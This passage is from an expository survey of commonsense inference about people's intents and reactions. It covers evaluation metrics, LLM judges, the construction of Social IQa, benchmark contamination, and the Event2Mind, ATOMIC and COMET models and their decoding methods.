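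Precision at 10 has the reverse problem. Suppose a model's list of others' reactions to the coffee event is "none" followed by nine feelings. Its recall is 100%, but a strict judge would accept only one answer in ten. As Bosselut and colleagues point out, "none" can appear only once on a list, so the other nine answers are bound to be wrong. If "none" is correct for 74% of events, as in Event2Mind, a system with flawless lists would score 0.74 × 10% + 0.26 × 100% = 33%. COMET's 37.7% looks much less like a failure next to that figure, though it comes from ATOMIC, where the proportions may differ and judges may be lenient.

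Sap and colleagues left cases out of the BLEU calculation if a third or more of the annotations were blank. This removes the distortion, but a model then gets no credit for correctly predicting that an event affects nobody else.

### Scoring against a distribution of answers

If the task is to estimate how likely each answer is, the natural comparison is with how often people give it. Cheng, Boratko and colleagues (2024), in *Every Answer Matters*, collected 100 human answers to each of 101 questions about missing details in everyday sentences, such as the purpose of an action or the tool someone used. They group answers that mean the same thing into clusters, assign the model's answers to those clusters, and compare the two distributions using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

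$$D_{KL}(P_g \,\|\, P_h) = \sum_c P_g(c) \ln \frac{P_g(c)}{P_h(c)}.$$

Here $P_g(c)$ is the share of human answers in cluster $c$ and $P_h(c)$ is the model's share. Zero is a perfect match.

Suppose 60 of 100 people say that PersonX drinks coffee to be alert, 25 for the taste and 15 to warm up. A model whose answers split 90, 8 and 2 scores 0.34, and a model whose answers split 55, 25 and 20 scores 0.01. Both models produce all three motives, so a check for missing answers can't separate them. "To wake up" and "to stay awake" fall into the same cluster, which takes care of the wording problem as well. (In practice, the researchers add one dummy answer to every cluster, since a cluster the model missed entirely would otherwise make the score infinite.)

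Clustering by hand can take ten minutes per question, so there is also an automatic version. On questions from the paper's own dataset, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with scores based on human clustering and matching, compared with about 0.25 for an older method that scores a ranked list. The automatic version reliably detects missing answers and answers in the wrong order. It is poor at detecting wrong proportions when the order is right, where the correlation is only about 0.2.

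The main obstacle is the number of answers needed. Cheng and colleagues calculate that 100 answers are enough to estimate a distribution over up to eight clusters reasonably well, so Event2Mind's two or three annotations per event are far too few. At their rate of 15 cents per answer, collecting 100 answers per event for just one relation in Event2Mind would cost about $370,000. Their respondents were all English speakers in the US, and their questions weren't about feelings.

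A model's sampled answers may also vary too little. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, drew 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated responses score 0.1 to 0.2. If models repeat themselves this much about motives, their samples will over-represent the most common answer.

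### Language models as judges

Researchers now often have a language model judge the answers, which is much cheaper than paying five people to judge each one. The evidence on whether this works for intents and reactions is indirect.

The closest test is in *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025). People and 17 language models rated the plausibility of answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The answers were to 50 questions from Social IQa, a multiple-choice test built from ATOMIC events. The average rating was about 3.2 for people, 3.1 for OpenAI's models and 3.0 for the others, though similar averages don't guarantee agreement on individual answers. When the researchers added a short argument for the answer, written by GPT-4o, people's average rating rose by 0.1 and the models' by about 0.6. For answers that the test counts as wrong, the models' ratings rose by more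 than 0.8 and people's by 0.47. A system that explains its answers could therefore get a better score from a model judge without giving better answers.

Agreement can be high when the choice is simple. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared nine models with 100 human labels per item. On AlphaNLI, where the task is to choose the likelier of two explanations for what happened, the best judge matched the human majority on 91.2% of items. A majority vote of all nine did worse, at 88.7%, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, they are worth about

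$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.328, that is 2.5. Unanimous model judges are therefore less reassuring than they look.

Free-text intents are probably harder to judge than a choice between two explanations, because several can be equally good. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and found that model judges' scores tracked people's average ratings less well when responses were similar in quality or when people disagreed.

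Results from other fields are mixed. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), several models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.8, but the task did not involve common sense. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports only weak correlations (0.16 to 0.33) between three model judges and the human consensus on legal reasoning, even though the models agreed with each other more than the people did. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), model judges relied more than people did on surface overlap with the reference answer, which is also the main fault of BLEU.

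Model judges may also confuse the relations. In *Commonsense Generation and Evaluation for Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models*, Estecha-Garitagoitia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write dialogue turns that each expressed one of 12 ATOMIC-style relations, then asked GPT-4 to identify the relation. Its first choice was right 24% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. No people checked the turns, so the errors may come from poorly written turns or overlapping definitions. GPT-4 and most of the judges in the Palta and Kohli studies are also old models by now, and newer ones may do better.

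### Which measures to report

The most useful main score is human precision for the single most probable answer, because it doesn't depend on wording and can't be raised by padding a list. It should be reported with a distributional score, since a model that always gives the safest motive can have excellent precision and miss all the other motives people would think of. The distributional score can be computed on part of the test set. Collecting 100 answers for each of three relations on 100 events would cost about $4,500 at the rate Cheng and colleagues paid.

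Answers of "none" need a separate score for how often the system correctly judges whether the event has an intent and whether it affects anyone else. This score should appear next to that of a system that always gives the more common answer. The other measures can then cover only the events with something to infer. Cross-entropy is fine for choosing between versions of one model. BLEU, METEOR and recall at 10 are now mainly useful for comparison with older papers.

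A language model can do most of the judging if people also judge a random sample of the same answers and the researchers publish the agreement for each relation. Its prompt should include the event and the answer but not the system's explanation, and probably not the gold answer either, given the results on surface overlap.

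## Testing with multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice tests avoid most of the trouble with scoring free text. The system picks one of a few answers, so wording doesn't matter, and its accuracy is the share of picks that match the gold answer. However, someone has to write plausible wrong answers, and the gold answer has to be better than the other options, not just acceptable.

*SOCIAL IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known multiple-choice test about everyday social events. It was built from ATOMIC and has 37,588 questions with three answer choices each.

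### Building Social IQa

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk first turned ATOMIC's event phrases into ordinary sentences by adding names and filling in blanks, so "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor" became "Alex spilled food all over the floor". Workers then received one of these sentences with a question generated from one of ATOMIC's nine relations. They added detail to the sentence to make a longer context, reworded the question if it was too vague, and wrote two right answers and two wrong ones. In the finished version of this example, Alex has spilled the food she just prepared and made a huge mess. The question asks what she will want to do next, and the correct answer is "mop up".

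Wrong answers that people write on purpose often have a recognisable style. One wrong answer about Alex, "run around in the mess", sounds wrong even to someone who hasn't read the question. A model could learn to avoid such answers and score well without knowing anything about spilled food.

The researchers therefore collected two more wrong answers per question using a method they call question-switching. Workers saw the same context with a different question, in this case what Alex needed to do before the spill, and wrote correct answers to it, such as "have slippery hands" and "get ready to eat". Both answers fit the story, and their style doesn't show that they are wrong because the workers were trying to answer correctly. They are wrong only because the real question is about what happens after the spill.

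To check this, Sap and colleagues compared the emotional tone of right and wrong answers, using published ratings of how pleasant, intense and powerful individual words are. The switched answers differed from the right ones by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, and the deliberately wrong answers by considerably more.

The researchers kept the two of the four wrong answers that followed least from the right answer, so a finished question can contain zero, one or two switched answers. New workers then answered each question, and the researchers dropped any question without a majority answer. They also removed development and test questions that a classifier could easily answer from style.

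Question-switching can also leave clues. In another item, Kai has used Will's computer to buy something from Amazon, and the question is what Kai will want to do next. One answer is "wanted to save money on shipping". A worker probably wrote it for a question about Kai's motive, and the past tense alone rules it out.

In Social IQa, 12% of the questions are about intents (why someone did something) and 21% are about reactions (how someone feels afterwards). The rest cover what people want or need to do, what happens to them and how others would describe them. The researchers generated no questions from cases where ATOMIC's annotators had answered "none", so Social IQa doesn't test whether a model recognises that an event was unintended or affected nobody else.

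### Answering without the question

The first scores, now out of date, came from BERT-large, a pretrained language model with 340 million parameters that Sap and colleagues fine-tuned on the 33,410 training questions. It got 64.5% of the test questions right, compared with 84.4% for people and 33.3% for random guessing. Some of its mistakes confused the people in the event. When Alex beat the older and stronger Aubrey at arm wrestling, for example, BERT-large answered that Alex would feel ashamed. GPT-3 later made the same kind of mistake.

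The researchers also hid parts of each question in the development set from the model:

| What BERT-large received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Context, question and answers | 66.0% |
| Question and answers | 52.7% |
| Context and answers | 52.1% |
| Answers only | 45.5% |

If right and wrong answers were indistinguishable on their own, a model shown only the answers would score 33.3%. BERT-large scored 12 points higher, more than a third of the 33 points it gained over chance when given the full input. So despite the question-switching, the right answers still differ from the wrong ones in ways unrelated to the situation, and part of a model's score may come from these differences.

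Choosing the right answer from the options alone is sometimes legitimate. One question about what someone will want to do next has the wrong answer "lose her credit card", which hardly anyone would want in any situation. The options can also reveal the question. If they are "inconvenienced", "grateful" and "angry", the question is obviously about a feeling. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) try to separate the harmless cases from the harmful ones in *BenchMarker*. They have language models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. They count a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guessed question doesn't match the real one.

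Much of BERT-large's advantage probably came from fine-tuning. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, without training it on the task. Choosing the answer to which Gopher assigned the highest probability without any context gave 36.3% accuracy, barely above chance. BERT-large was fine-tuned on thousands of questions produced by the same procedure, so it could learn what their right answers tend to look like. The comparison isn't exact, since BERT-large learned to classify answers and Gopher only assigned them probabilities.

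Social IQa is still less vulnerable than some tests to guessing from the answers alone. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the likeliest continuation of a scene, Gopher scored 57.0% when it saw only the answers, compared with 25% for random guessing. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) removed the text that HellaSwag's answers are supposed to continue and found that about 68% of models' predictions stayed the same.

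### Accuracy since 2019

Sap and colleagues estimated from BERT-large's learning curve that the model would need nearly a million training questions to pass 80% on Social IQa. Two years later, *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021) reported 83.2% for the 11-billion-parameter model UNICORN. Its developers fine-tuned it on six commonsense tests together and then on Social IQa alone.

Models without fine-tuning scored much lower. Gopher scored 50.2% with no worked examples and 57.5% with 64 of them in its input. Hoffmann and colleagues think the examples helped because Social IQa is worded unnaturally, so a model needs to be shown what kind of answer to give. To make the wording more natural, they turned each question into a sentence for the model to complete, such as "Jordan felt ...". For a version of Gopher with 7 billion parameters, scores ranged from 43.9% to 48.5% depending on the format and scoring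 rule, while making the model about 40 times larger added only about two points.

Hoffmann and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need more than 100 trillion parameters to match people on Social IQa. This forecast also soon proved wrong. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) gave nine models ten worked examples each and showed them all three options at once. Yi 34B, with an eighth of Gopher's parameters, scored 87.0% on a sample of the questions. Neither forecast accounted for changes in how researchers trained and prompted models, since one considered only the amount of training data and the other only model size. Gopher had to rate each answer without seeing the others, so some of the improvement since then comes from changes to the test set-up.

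| Year | Model | Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BERT-large | fine-tuned; test set | 64.5% |
| 2021 | UNICORN | fine-tuned on six tests, then on this one | 83.2% |
| 2021 | Gopher | no examples; development set | 50.2% |
| 2021 | Gopher | 64 examples; development set | 57.5% |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 10 examples, options shown together; sample of development set | 81.7% |
| 2024 | Yi 34B | same as GPT-4 | 87.0% |

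Human accuracy also depends on the questions. It is 84.4% on the test set, 86.9% on the development set and 89.1% on the sample that Palta and colleagues used. Most later scores are for the development set because the test answers aren't public, so the human figure to compare them with is 86.9%.

Published Social IQa scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 models and other recent systems on HellaSwag and two more commonsense tests, but not on Social IQa. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested 23 open models on Social IQa, but they came from older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Today's best models are much stronger than GPT-4 was in early 2024 and would very likely score at least as well. Knowing which questions they still get wrong would be more useful than knowing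 their scores.

### Test questions in training data

The development questions and their answers have been online since 2019, so a model's pretraining data may include them. The best direct evidence is in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which classes 63% of Social IQa as contaminated, meaning that similar text exists in Llama 3's training data.

The overlap is probably less serious than it sounds. The report estimates its effect by comparing accuracy on the whole test with accuracy on the clean questions alone. Whole-test accuracy was 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6 points higher for the three sizes of Llama 3. If 63% of the questions raise the total by 2.6 points, the model did about 2.6 / 0.63 = 4.1 points better on contaminated questions than on clean ones. For each test, the report uses the definition of overlap that produced the largest significant gain, so these estimates are more likely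 to be too high than too low. However, the contaminated questions may differ in difficulty from the clean ones, which would distort the estimates in either direction.

For comparison, *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) estimates gains of 18% on a programming test and 25% on a set of hard reasoning tasks for the largest of the original Llama models. A difference of two or three points on Social IQa is about the size of the gap between Yi 34B and people, though it wouldn't turn a weak model into a strong one.

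Developers can also train openly on Social IQa's 33,410 training questions. *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026), for example, includes Social IQa in a fine-tuning set of about 170,000 examples from eight tasks. This is legitimate, and the original researchers made sure that training and test questions never came from the same ATOMIC event. But a model trained on these questions has had the same chance as BERT-large to learn their writers' habits. A score described as "zero-shot", meaning without worked examples in the prompt, isn't really zero-shot if the developer had already trained the model on this set.

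### Rating each answer separately

*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) criticises Social IQa as noisy, with very ambiguous answers. Palta and colleagues set out to measure the problem, reasoning that people who rate each answer separately should rate the gold answer highest if it is the most plausible.

Five people rated each answer to 125 questions, drawn at random from the development set, on a scale from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"). Nobody rated more than one answer to the same question, so the ratings were independent of the alternatives. Other people saw the complete questions and voted for the best answer. Each question received five votes, and five more if the vote was close.

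In 28 of the 125 questions (22.4%), the answer with the highest average rating was not the gold answer. In one of them, Ash has redeemed themselves by retaking a test they had failed, and the question is how Ash will feel. The ratings were:

| Answer | Five ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| relieved | 5, 2, 5, 5, 4 | 4.2 |
| accomplished | 4, 2, 5, 2, 5 | 3.6 |
| proud | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 |

"Proud" has the highest rating, but the gold answer is one of the other two. Ash could easily feel all three at once, so choosing "proud" is not a misunderstanding of the event.

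The example also shows a weakness of the method: with only five ratings per answer, a single rating can noticeably change the average. One person gave "relieved" a 2, and without that rating its average would be 4.75, almost the same as that of "proud". Some of the 28 mismatches must therefore be due to chance. Agreement among the raters was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, compared with 0.66 among those who chose from all three answers.

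Chance doesn't explain most of them, though. Palta and colleagues read the 28 questions and found that most had visible faults. They then read 28 of the other questions, most of which had no prominent fault. The most common faults were ambiguity and answers that don't fit the question. One question is what Skylar needs to do before going back to check the stove. The options are "anxious", "good" and "needed to have turned on the toaster", none of which fits. "Anxious" and "good" look like answers to a question about feelings, so question-switching may have caused the fault.

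Both people and models matched the gold answer less often on the problematic questions:

| | Sound questions | Problematic questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.4% | 71.2% | 89.1% |
| Yi 34B | 94.4% | 61.5% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4 | 89.9% | 53.8% | 81.7% |
| Average of nine models | 84.1% | 53.8% | 77.3% |

These percentages correspond to 89 sound and 26 problematic questions, presumably because the other ten served as worked examples. GPT-4 therefore answered 14 of the 26 problematic questions correctly (53.8%). It trailed people by 17 points, but that is a difference of only four or five questions, too few to establish that models handle ambiguity worse than people do. It is clearer that GPT-4's overall score understates its ability, because 12 of its 21 errors were on questions with a doubtful gold answer.

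The gold answer is probably wrong by popular vote on closer to 11% of questions than 22.4%, at least among the raters, who all lived in the United States and had university degrees. When people saw all three options, the majority still chose the gold answer on 71% of the problematic questions. Across problematic and unproblematic questions together, the majority rejected it in about 12 of 115 cases, or 11%.

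### Interpreting a score near the human figure

A model that scores in the high eighties can usually pick, from three options, the answer most people would choose. On the sound questions, Yi 34B already matched people in 2024. There isn't much room to improve on that, because the human figure of 89.1% comes from majority votes. A model that scored 95% would often be agreeing with gold answers that most people reject. Such a score would be better evidence of contamination, or of training on Social IQa, than of unusual social insight.

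Faulty questions matter less for comparing models with each other. Gevers and Daelemans tested their 23 models on the full development set and on a filtered version with about 1,300 of its roughly 2,000 questions. The models ranked largely the same on both. Scores on the filtered version were also no better than scores on the full set at predicting how the models did on other tasks.

Neither version is a good guide to social understanding in general. Gevers and Daelemans compared Social IQa and three other commonsense tests with eight tasks that require similar knowledge in a fuller context, such as recognising sarcasm or a speaker's emotion. On average, only about one of the three best models on a commonsense test was also among the three best on another task. The commonsense tests did predict performance on false-belief questions, but so did a set of questions on algebra, logic and college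 mathematics. None of the correlations remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for model size, model family and scores on unrelated tests. With 23 models and as few as 31 questions in some tasks, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, a high score on Social IQa may reflect a model's general ability as much as its understanding of people.

The overall score is too broad to show how well a model infers intents and reactions, since two thirds of it comes from other kinds of question. Accuracy on the motive and reaction questions alone would be more informative. The development set has about 640 of them, enough to measure a score of 87% to within about three points. This still wouldn't test whether a model can come up with an answer without being given choices, which is the harder half of the task.

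## Training a model on annotated events

A model trained on annotated events can produce intents and reactions for events that nobody has annotated. Three generations of these models appeared in 2018 and 2019: the Event2Mind model, the ATOMIC model and COMET. They are small by current standards, and general-purpose language models can now do the task without special training. Researchers still use COMET in other systems, however.

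"PersonX drinks coffee in the morning" will serve as the example for all three.

### Event2Mind: one vector per event

A neural network calculates with numbers, so it first has to replace each word with a vector, a list of numbers. Rashkin and colleagues used vectors of 300 numbers that an earlier program had learned from Google News by predicting which words occur near each other. "Coffee" and "tea" have similar vectors because they occur in similar sentences, so what a model learns about drinking tea partly carries over to coffee.

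The coffee event has six words, or 1,800 numbers. An encoder $f$ compresses them into a single event vector of 100 or 300 numbers:

$$h_E = f(e_1, \dots, e_n),$$

where $e_1, \dots, e_n$ are the word vectors.

The researchers tried four encoders, two of which ignore word order. Mean pooling averages the word vectors, and max pooling keeps the largest value in each of the 300 positions. Both methods give "PersonX leaves home for work" and "PersonX leaves work for home" the same event vector, although the likely intents are quite different.

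The other two encoders compose the words, so the order matters. A convolutional network combines neighbouring words, such as "drinks coffee", using learned weights. A recurrent network goes through the event one word at a time and updates a running summary:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t.$$

Here $\tilde{h}_t$ is a candidate summary that the network computes from the current word and the previous summary. The gate $z_t$ contains numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old summary to replace, and $\odot$ means multiplying position by position. One network reads the event from "PersonX" to "morning" and another reads it backwards. Their final summaries are joined to form the event vector.

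Three decoders then turn the event vector into an intent, a reaction for the agent and a reaction for others. In the simpler version, each decoder ranks a fixed list of 14,034 words and short phrases. For intents, it computes

$$p(a \mid e, \text{xIntent}) = \text{softmax}(W_i h_E + b_i).$$

The learned numbers $W_i$ and $b_i$ give every phrase a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the list contained only "stay awake", "have energy" and "be mean", with scores of 3, 2 and −2, their probabilities would be 73%, 27% and 0.5%.

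In the other version, each decoder is a recurrent network that writes an answer word by word from a vocabulary of 7,110 words. Its first summary is the event vector. At each step it computes

$$p(w_{t+1} \mid e, w_1, \dots, w_t) = \text{softmax}(W_i h_t^{\text{dec}} + b_i),$$

where $h_t^{\text{dec}}$ is the summary after word $w_t$. For the coffee event it might write "stay", update the summary and then write "awake". This decoder can write answers that aren't on any list. A ranking decoder could never return "communicate something without being rude", an intent from the corpus, because its phrases have at most three words.

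The encoder and all three decoders train together. For each example, the training program adjusts their parameters to reduce the total

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p(a_{\text{xIntent}} \mid e) - \ln p(a_{\text{xReact}} \mid e) - \ln p(a_{\text{oReact}} \mid e).$$

If an annotator answered "stay awake", "alert" and "none" for the coffee event, the loss falls as the model gives these answers higher probability. All three terms of the loss depend on the same event vector, so every answer helps train the encoder. Rashkin and colleagues don't report results for three separately trained models, so it isn't clear whether sharing the encoder improved the predictions.

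On the test set, recall at 10 (how often the gold answer was among the model's ten most probable) was as follows:

| Encoder | Decoder | Intent | Agent's reaction | Others' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | ranks phrases | 31% | 37% | 67% |
| Mean pooling | ranks phrases | 34% | 40% | 68% |
| Convolutional | ranks phrases | 37% | 44% | 69% |
| Recurrent, 300 numbers | ranks phrases | 36% | 43% | 69% |
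| Recurrent, 100 numbers | ranks phrases | 37% | 43% | 68% |
| Mean pooling | writes words | 40% | 38% | 66% |
| Convolutional | writes words | 43% | 40% | 67% |
| Recurrent, 100 numbers | writes words | 40% | 40% | 67% |

Composing the words added little compared with averaging them. When the decoders ranked phrases, composition raised intent recall from 34% to 36% or 37%. When they wrote words, intent recall rose from 40% to 43% with the convolutional encoder and didn't change with the recurrent one. Rashkin and colleagues write that much of the improvement was in intents, but with ranking decoders, test recall for the agent's reactions rose at least as much (3 to 4 points). The small gain makes sense because the events average only 4.6 words and few change meaning when the words are rearranged. For example, the words "drinks", "coffee" and "morning", in any order, are nearly enough to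 identify the event.

The type of decoder made more difference. With the averaging encoder, writing out answers instead of ranking a list of short phrases raised recall by six points for intents but lowered it by two for the agent's reactions. Intents are longer than reactions, so ranking short phrases suits reactions better.

Human judges also usually preferred the written answers, especially for intents. They accepted slightly more answers from the recurrent model that writes words than from any other model. The researchers chose this model for their later analyses, although the convolutional version had better recall.

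To find out what the event vectors capture, Rashkin and colleagues took a few pairs of events and decoded answers from points along the line between their vectors. When one event had mostly positive answers and the other mostly negative ones, the answers changed gradually along the line. Replacing a single verb, such as "washes" with "cuts", also changed the answers. These few chosen examples can't show how reliably this happens.

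### ATOMIC: sharing encoders between relations

ATOMIC has nine relations, so Sap and colleagues had to decide which ones should share an encoder. They kept the recurrent encoders and the decoders that write word by word, but added 1,024 numbers from ELMo to the 300 ready-made numbers representing each word. ELMo is a pretrained language model whose vector for a word depends on the rest of the sentence, so "cold" gets different vectors in "PersonX catches a cold" and "PersonX drinks a cold beer".

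The baseline consists of nine separately trained models, one per relation, so the encoder for xIntent learns only from intents. An encoder shared with xNeed also learns from answers about what PersonX had to do beforehand, such as brew or buy the coffee. Both kinds of answer depend on recognizing that coffee is a drink people prepare and consume for a purpose.

The researchers tried three ways to group the relations:

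- **By will.** One encoder serves the four relations about things people choose or want (xIntent, xNeed, xWant and oWant). Another serves the five about things that happen to people or describe them (xReact, xEffect, xAttr, oReact and oEffect).
- **By person.** One encoder serves the six relations about PersonX, and another serves the three about others.
- **By time.** One encoder serves what comes before the event (xIntent and xNeed), and another serves what follows it. This version leaves out xAttr, which is neither.

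Each relation still has its own decoder, and training minimizes the average cross-entropy across the relations. Human judges then rated ten answers per relation for 100 test events. The figures are precision at 10, the share of answers they accepted:

| Model | xIntent | xReact | oReact | Average of all relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine separate models | 51.7% | 63.6% | 32.9% | 45.3% |
| Grouped by person | 53.9% | 66.4% | 33.8% | 46.4% |
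| Grouped by time | 57.8% | 72.2% | 34.5% | 46.8% |
| Grouped by will | 61.3% | 71.2% | 36.0% | 47.9% |

Grouping by will raised precision by only 2.6 points on average, but by 9.6 points for intents and 7.7 for the agent's reactions. These two relations account for about 70% of the improvement. Precision fell slightly for two of the other relations.

The pattern also raises doubts about Event2Mind's design, in which intents and reactions share one encoder. Only one of ATOMIC's groupings, the one by person, puts xIntent and xReact together. These two relations gained just 2 or 3 points from it, compared with 6 to 10 points from the groupings that separate them. Perhaps the details of an event that explain why someone did it differ from those that explain how it feels afterwards. The evidence is limited, though, because Sap and colleagues didn't report a model with one encoder for all nine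 relations.

As with intents, BLEU ranked the nine separate models highest for the agent's reactions, although the judges rated them lowest.

### COMET: fine-tuning a whole language model

ATOMIC's models used ELMo, which was pretrained, but the networks that processed the event and generated the answer were trained from scratch. Bosselut and colleagues instead fine-tuned a complete pretrained language model, OpenAI's original GPT from 2018, on about 710,000 ATOMIC statements.

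COMET has no separate encoder and decoders. It joins the event, the relation and the answer in one sequence:

| Event | Relation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| PersonX drinks coffee in the morning | xIntent | to stay awake |

Each relation is a single new token, such as "xIntent". Its vector starts out random because the token did not appear in GPT's pretraining data, and fine-tuning then trains it. Replacing "xIntent" with "xReact" makes the same network predict a feeling, such as "alert", instead of an intent. All nine relations share all of the network's parameters.

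GPT is a transformer, a network in which each position in the sequence can draw directly on every earlier position. For each token, it computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The weight that position $t$ gives to an earlier position $j$ depends on how well the query at $t$ matches the key at $j$:

$$\alpha_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k})}.$$

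Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The network uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the values $v_j$. Each of its 12 layers does this 12 times in parallel, with different learned parameters each time, and then processes the results further. The formula ignores word order, so the network also uses a separate vector for each position.

As a result, COMET can use "coffee", "morning" and "xIntent" directly when it predicts the word after "to stay", instead of first compressing the event into 100 numbers.

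Fine-tuning minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(w_t \mid e, r, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the tokens of the answer. The event and the relation affect the predictions, but the loss does not include terms for predicting them. COMET therefore learns to answer questions about events without also learning to write events.

In the earlier cross-entropy example, most of the loss came from "stay", to which the model gave a probability of only 0.02, so training would push that word's probability up most strongly. If another annotator wrote "to have energy", that answer is also a training example and pushes up the probability of "have". Over many examples, the loss is lowest when the model divides its probability between answers in the same proportions as the annotators did. The training objective therefore matches the task, which is defined as estimating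 a distribution, even though each example contains only one answer.

Training lasted up to 50,000 steps of 64 examples each, or about four and a half passes through the data.

### How much pretraining helped

Bosselut and colleagues also trained the same network from random starting values, without GPT's pretraining. Judges again rated ten answers per relation for 100 events:

| Model | xIntent | xReact | oReact | Average of all relations |
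|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC's best model | 61.3% | 71.2% | 36.0% | 47.9% |
| COMET without pretraining | 58.9% | 64.5% | 35.4% | 49.5% |
| COMET | 68.3% | 76.2% | 37.7% | 56.5% |

Pretraining raised the average from 49.5% to 56.5%. It added 9 points for intents, nearly 12 for the agent's reactions, and only 2 for others' reactions, though the many "none" answers distort that last figure.

Without pretraining, the transformer did worse than ATOMIC's older recurrent model on intents and reactions. The transformer's average was higher mainly because it was better at predicting what people want or need to do. For inferring intents and reactions, then, the transformer architecture showed a visible benefit only when combined with pretraining. The comparison is slightly unfair to the transformer, since ATOMIC's model used ELMo's pretrained vectors.

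This is good evidence that ordinary text contains much of what a model needs to infer feelings and motives. The annotations still matter because the model learns from them which question to answer and in what form.

Grouping the relations no longer helped. The researchers gave COMET tokens marking whether a relation concerned PersonX or others, came before or after the event, and was voluntary or involuntary. Average precision fell from 56.5% to 53.6%, and precision for PersonX's reactions fell by ten points. Perplexity and BLEU improved slightly, so the automatic measures again disagreed with the judges. A network that shares all its parameters across relations can presumably learn from the examples which relations are similar.

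COMET also accepts ordinary names, although the events it was trained on used the placeholders PersonX and PersonY. Bosselut and colleagues show it producing inferences for "Tom asked Jessica if he could use her car". This makes it easier to use on stories and conversations, which contain names rather than placeholders.

### Turning probabilities into answers

A trained model gives probabilities for the next word, and a decoding method turns them into answers. The choice of decoding method affects the scores human raters give as much as the choice of model does.

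Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step, so it can miss the most probable answer. Suppose that after "to", the model gives "stay" a probability of 40% and "wake" 35%. "Awake" follows "stay" with a probability of 50%, while "up" follows "wake" with a probability of 95%. Greedy decoding chooses "stay" and produces "to stay awake", which has a probability of 0.40 × 0.50 = 20%, even though "to wake up" has a probability of 0.35 × 0.95 ≈ 33%.

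Beam search avoids this mistake by keeping several partial answers at every step. With a beam of two, it keeps both "to stay" and "to wake" and finds the better answer. A beam of ten also provides the list of ten answers needed to compute precision at 10.

Top-k sampling draws the next word at random from the $k$ most probable ones, in proportion to their probabilities. Repeating the process gives varied answers, but any draw can pick an unsuitable word.

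Bosselut and colleagues compared all three methods on the same COMET model:

| Method | Answers per event | xIntent | xReact | oReact | Average of all relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 89.6% | 92.2% | 69.8% | 77.5% |
| Beam search | 5 | 63.6% | 78.6% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Top-5 sampling | 5 | 58.8% | 81.0% | 44.0% | 53.3% |
| Beam search | 10 | 68.3% | 76.2% | 37.7% | 56.5% |
| Top-10 sampling | 10 | 47.1% | 72.6% | 37.4% | 43.6% |
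| Human-written answers | varies | 91.4% | 95.2% | 86.1% | 86.2% |

When beam search and sampling each produced ten answers, sampling's precision was 21 points lower for intents but less than four points lower for the agent's reactions. An intent usually has several words, and one badly sampled word can make it wrong, whereas a reaction is often a single word. With five answers each, sampling did slightly better than beam search on the agent's reactions, perhaps because it can return a safe answer such as "happy" more than once.

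The greedy result of 77.5% is not comparable with the 56.5% for ten answers, even though both come from the same model. Longer lists bring in less likely answers and the "none" problem, and the judges' task was also different. They selected every answer that seemed valid from a list, but saw the greedy answer as one complete statement and said whether it was valid. People may skip an acceptable item in a list because others look better, but they have to give a verdict on a statement shown alone.

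The ratings also seem somewhat noisy. Precision for intents rose from 63.6% with five answers to 68.3% with ten, although the longer list should have contained worse answers. Differences of a few points between rows therefore don't mean much.

Greedy decoding is closest to how people would use such a system, since most applications need one good answer. With only 100 events, COMET's small shortfalls under greedy decoding on intents and the agent's reactions could be due to chance, but the 16-point gap on others' reactions is more likely to be real.

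Even this comparison with people is inexact because the human figures come from Sap and colleagues, whose judges selected valid answers from lists of varying length. If judging from a list lowers the scores, the comparison slightly overstates COMET's greedy result relative to the human one.

### COMET in 2025 and 2026

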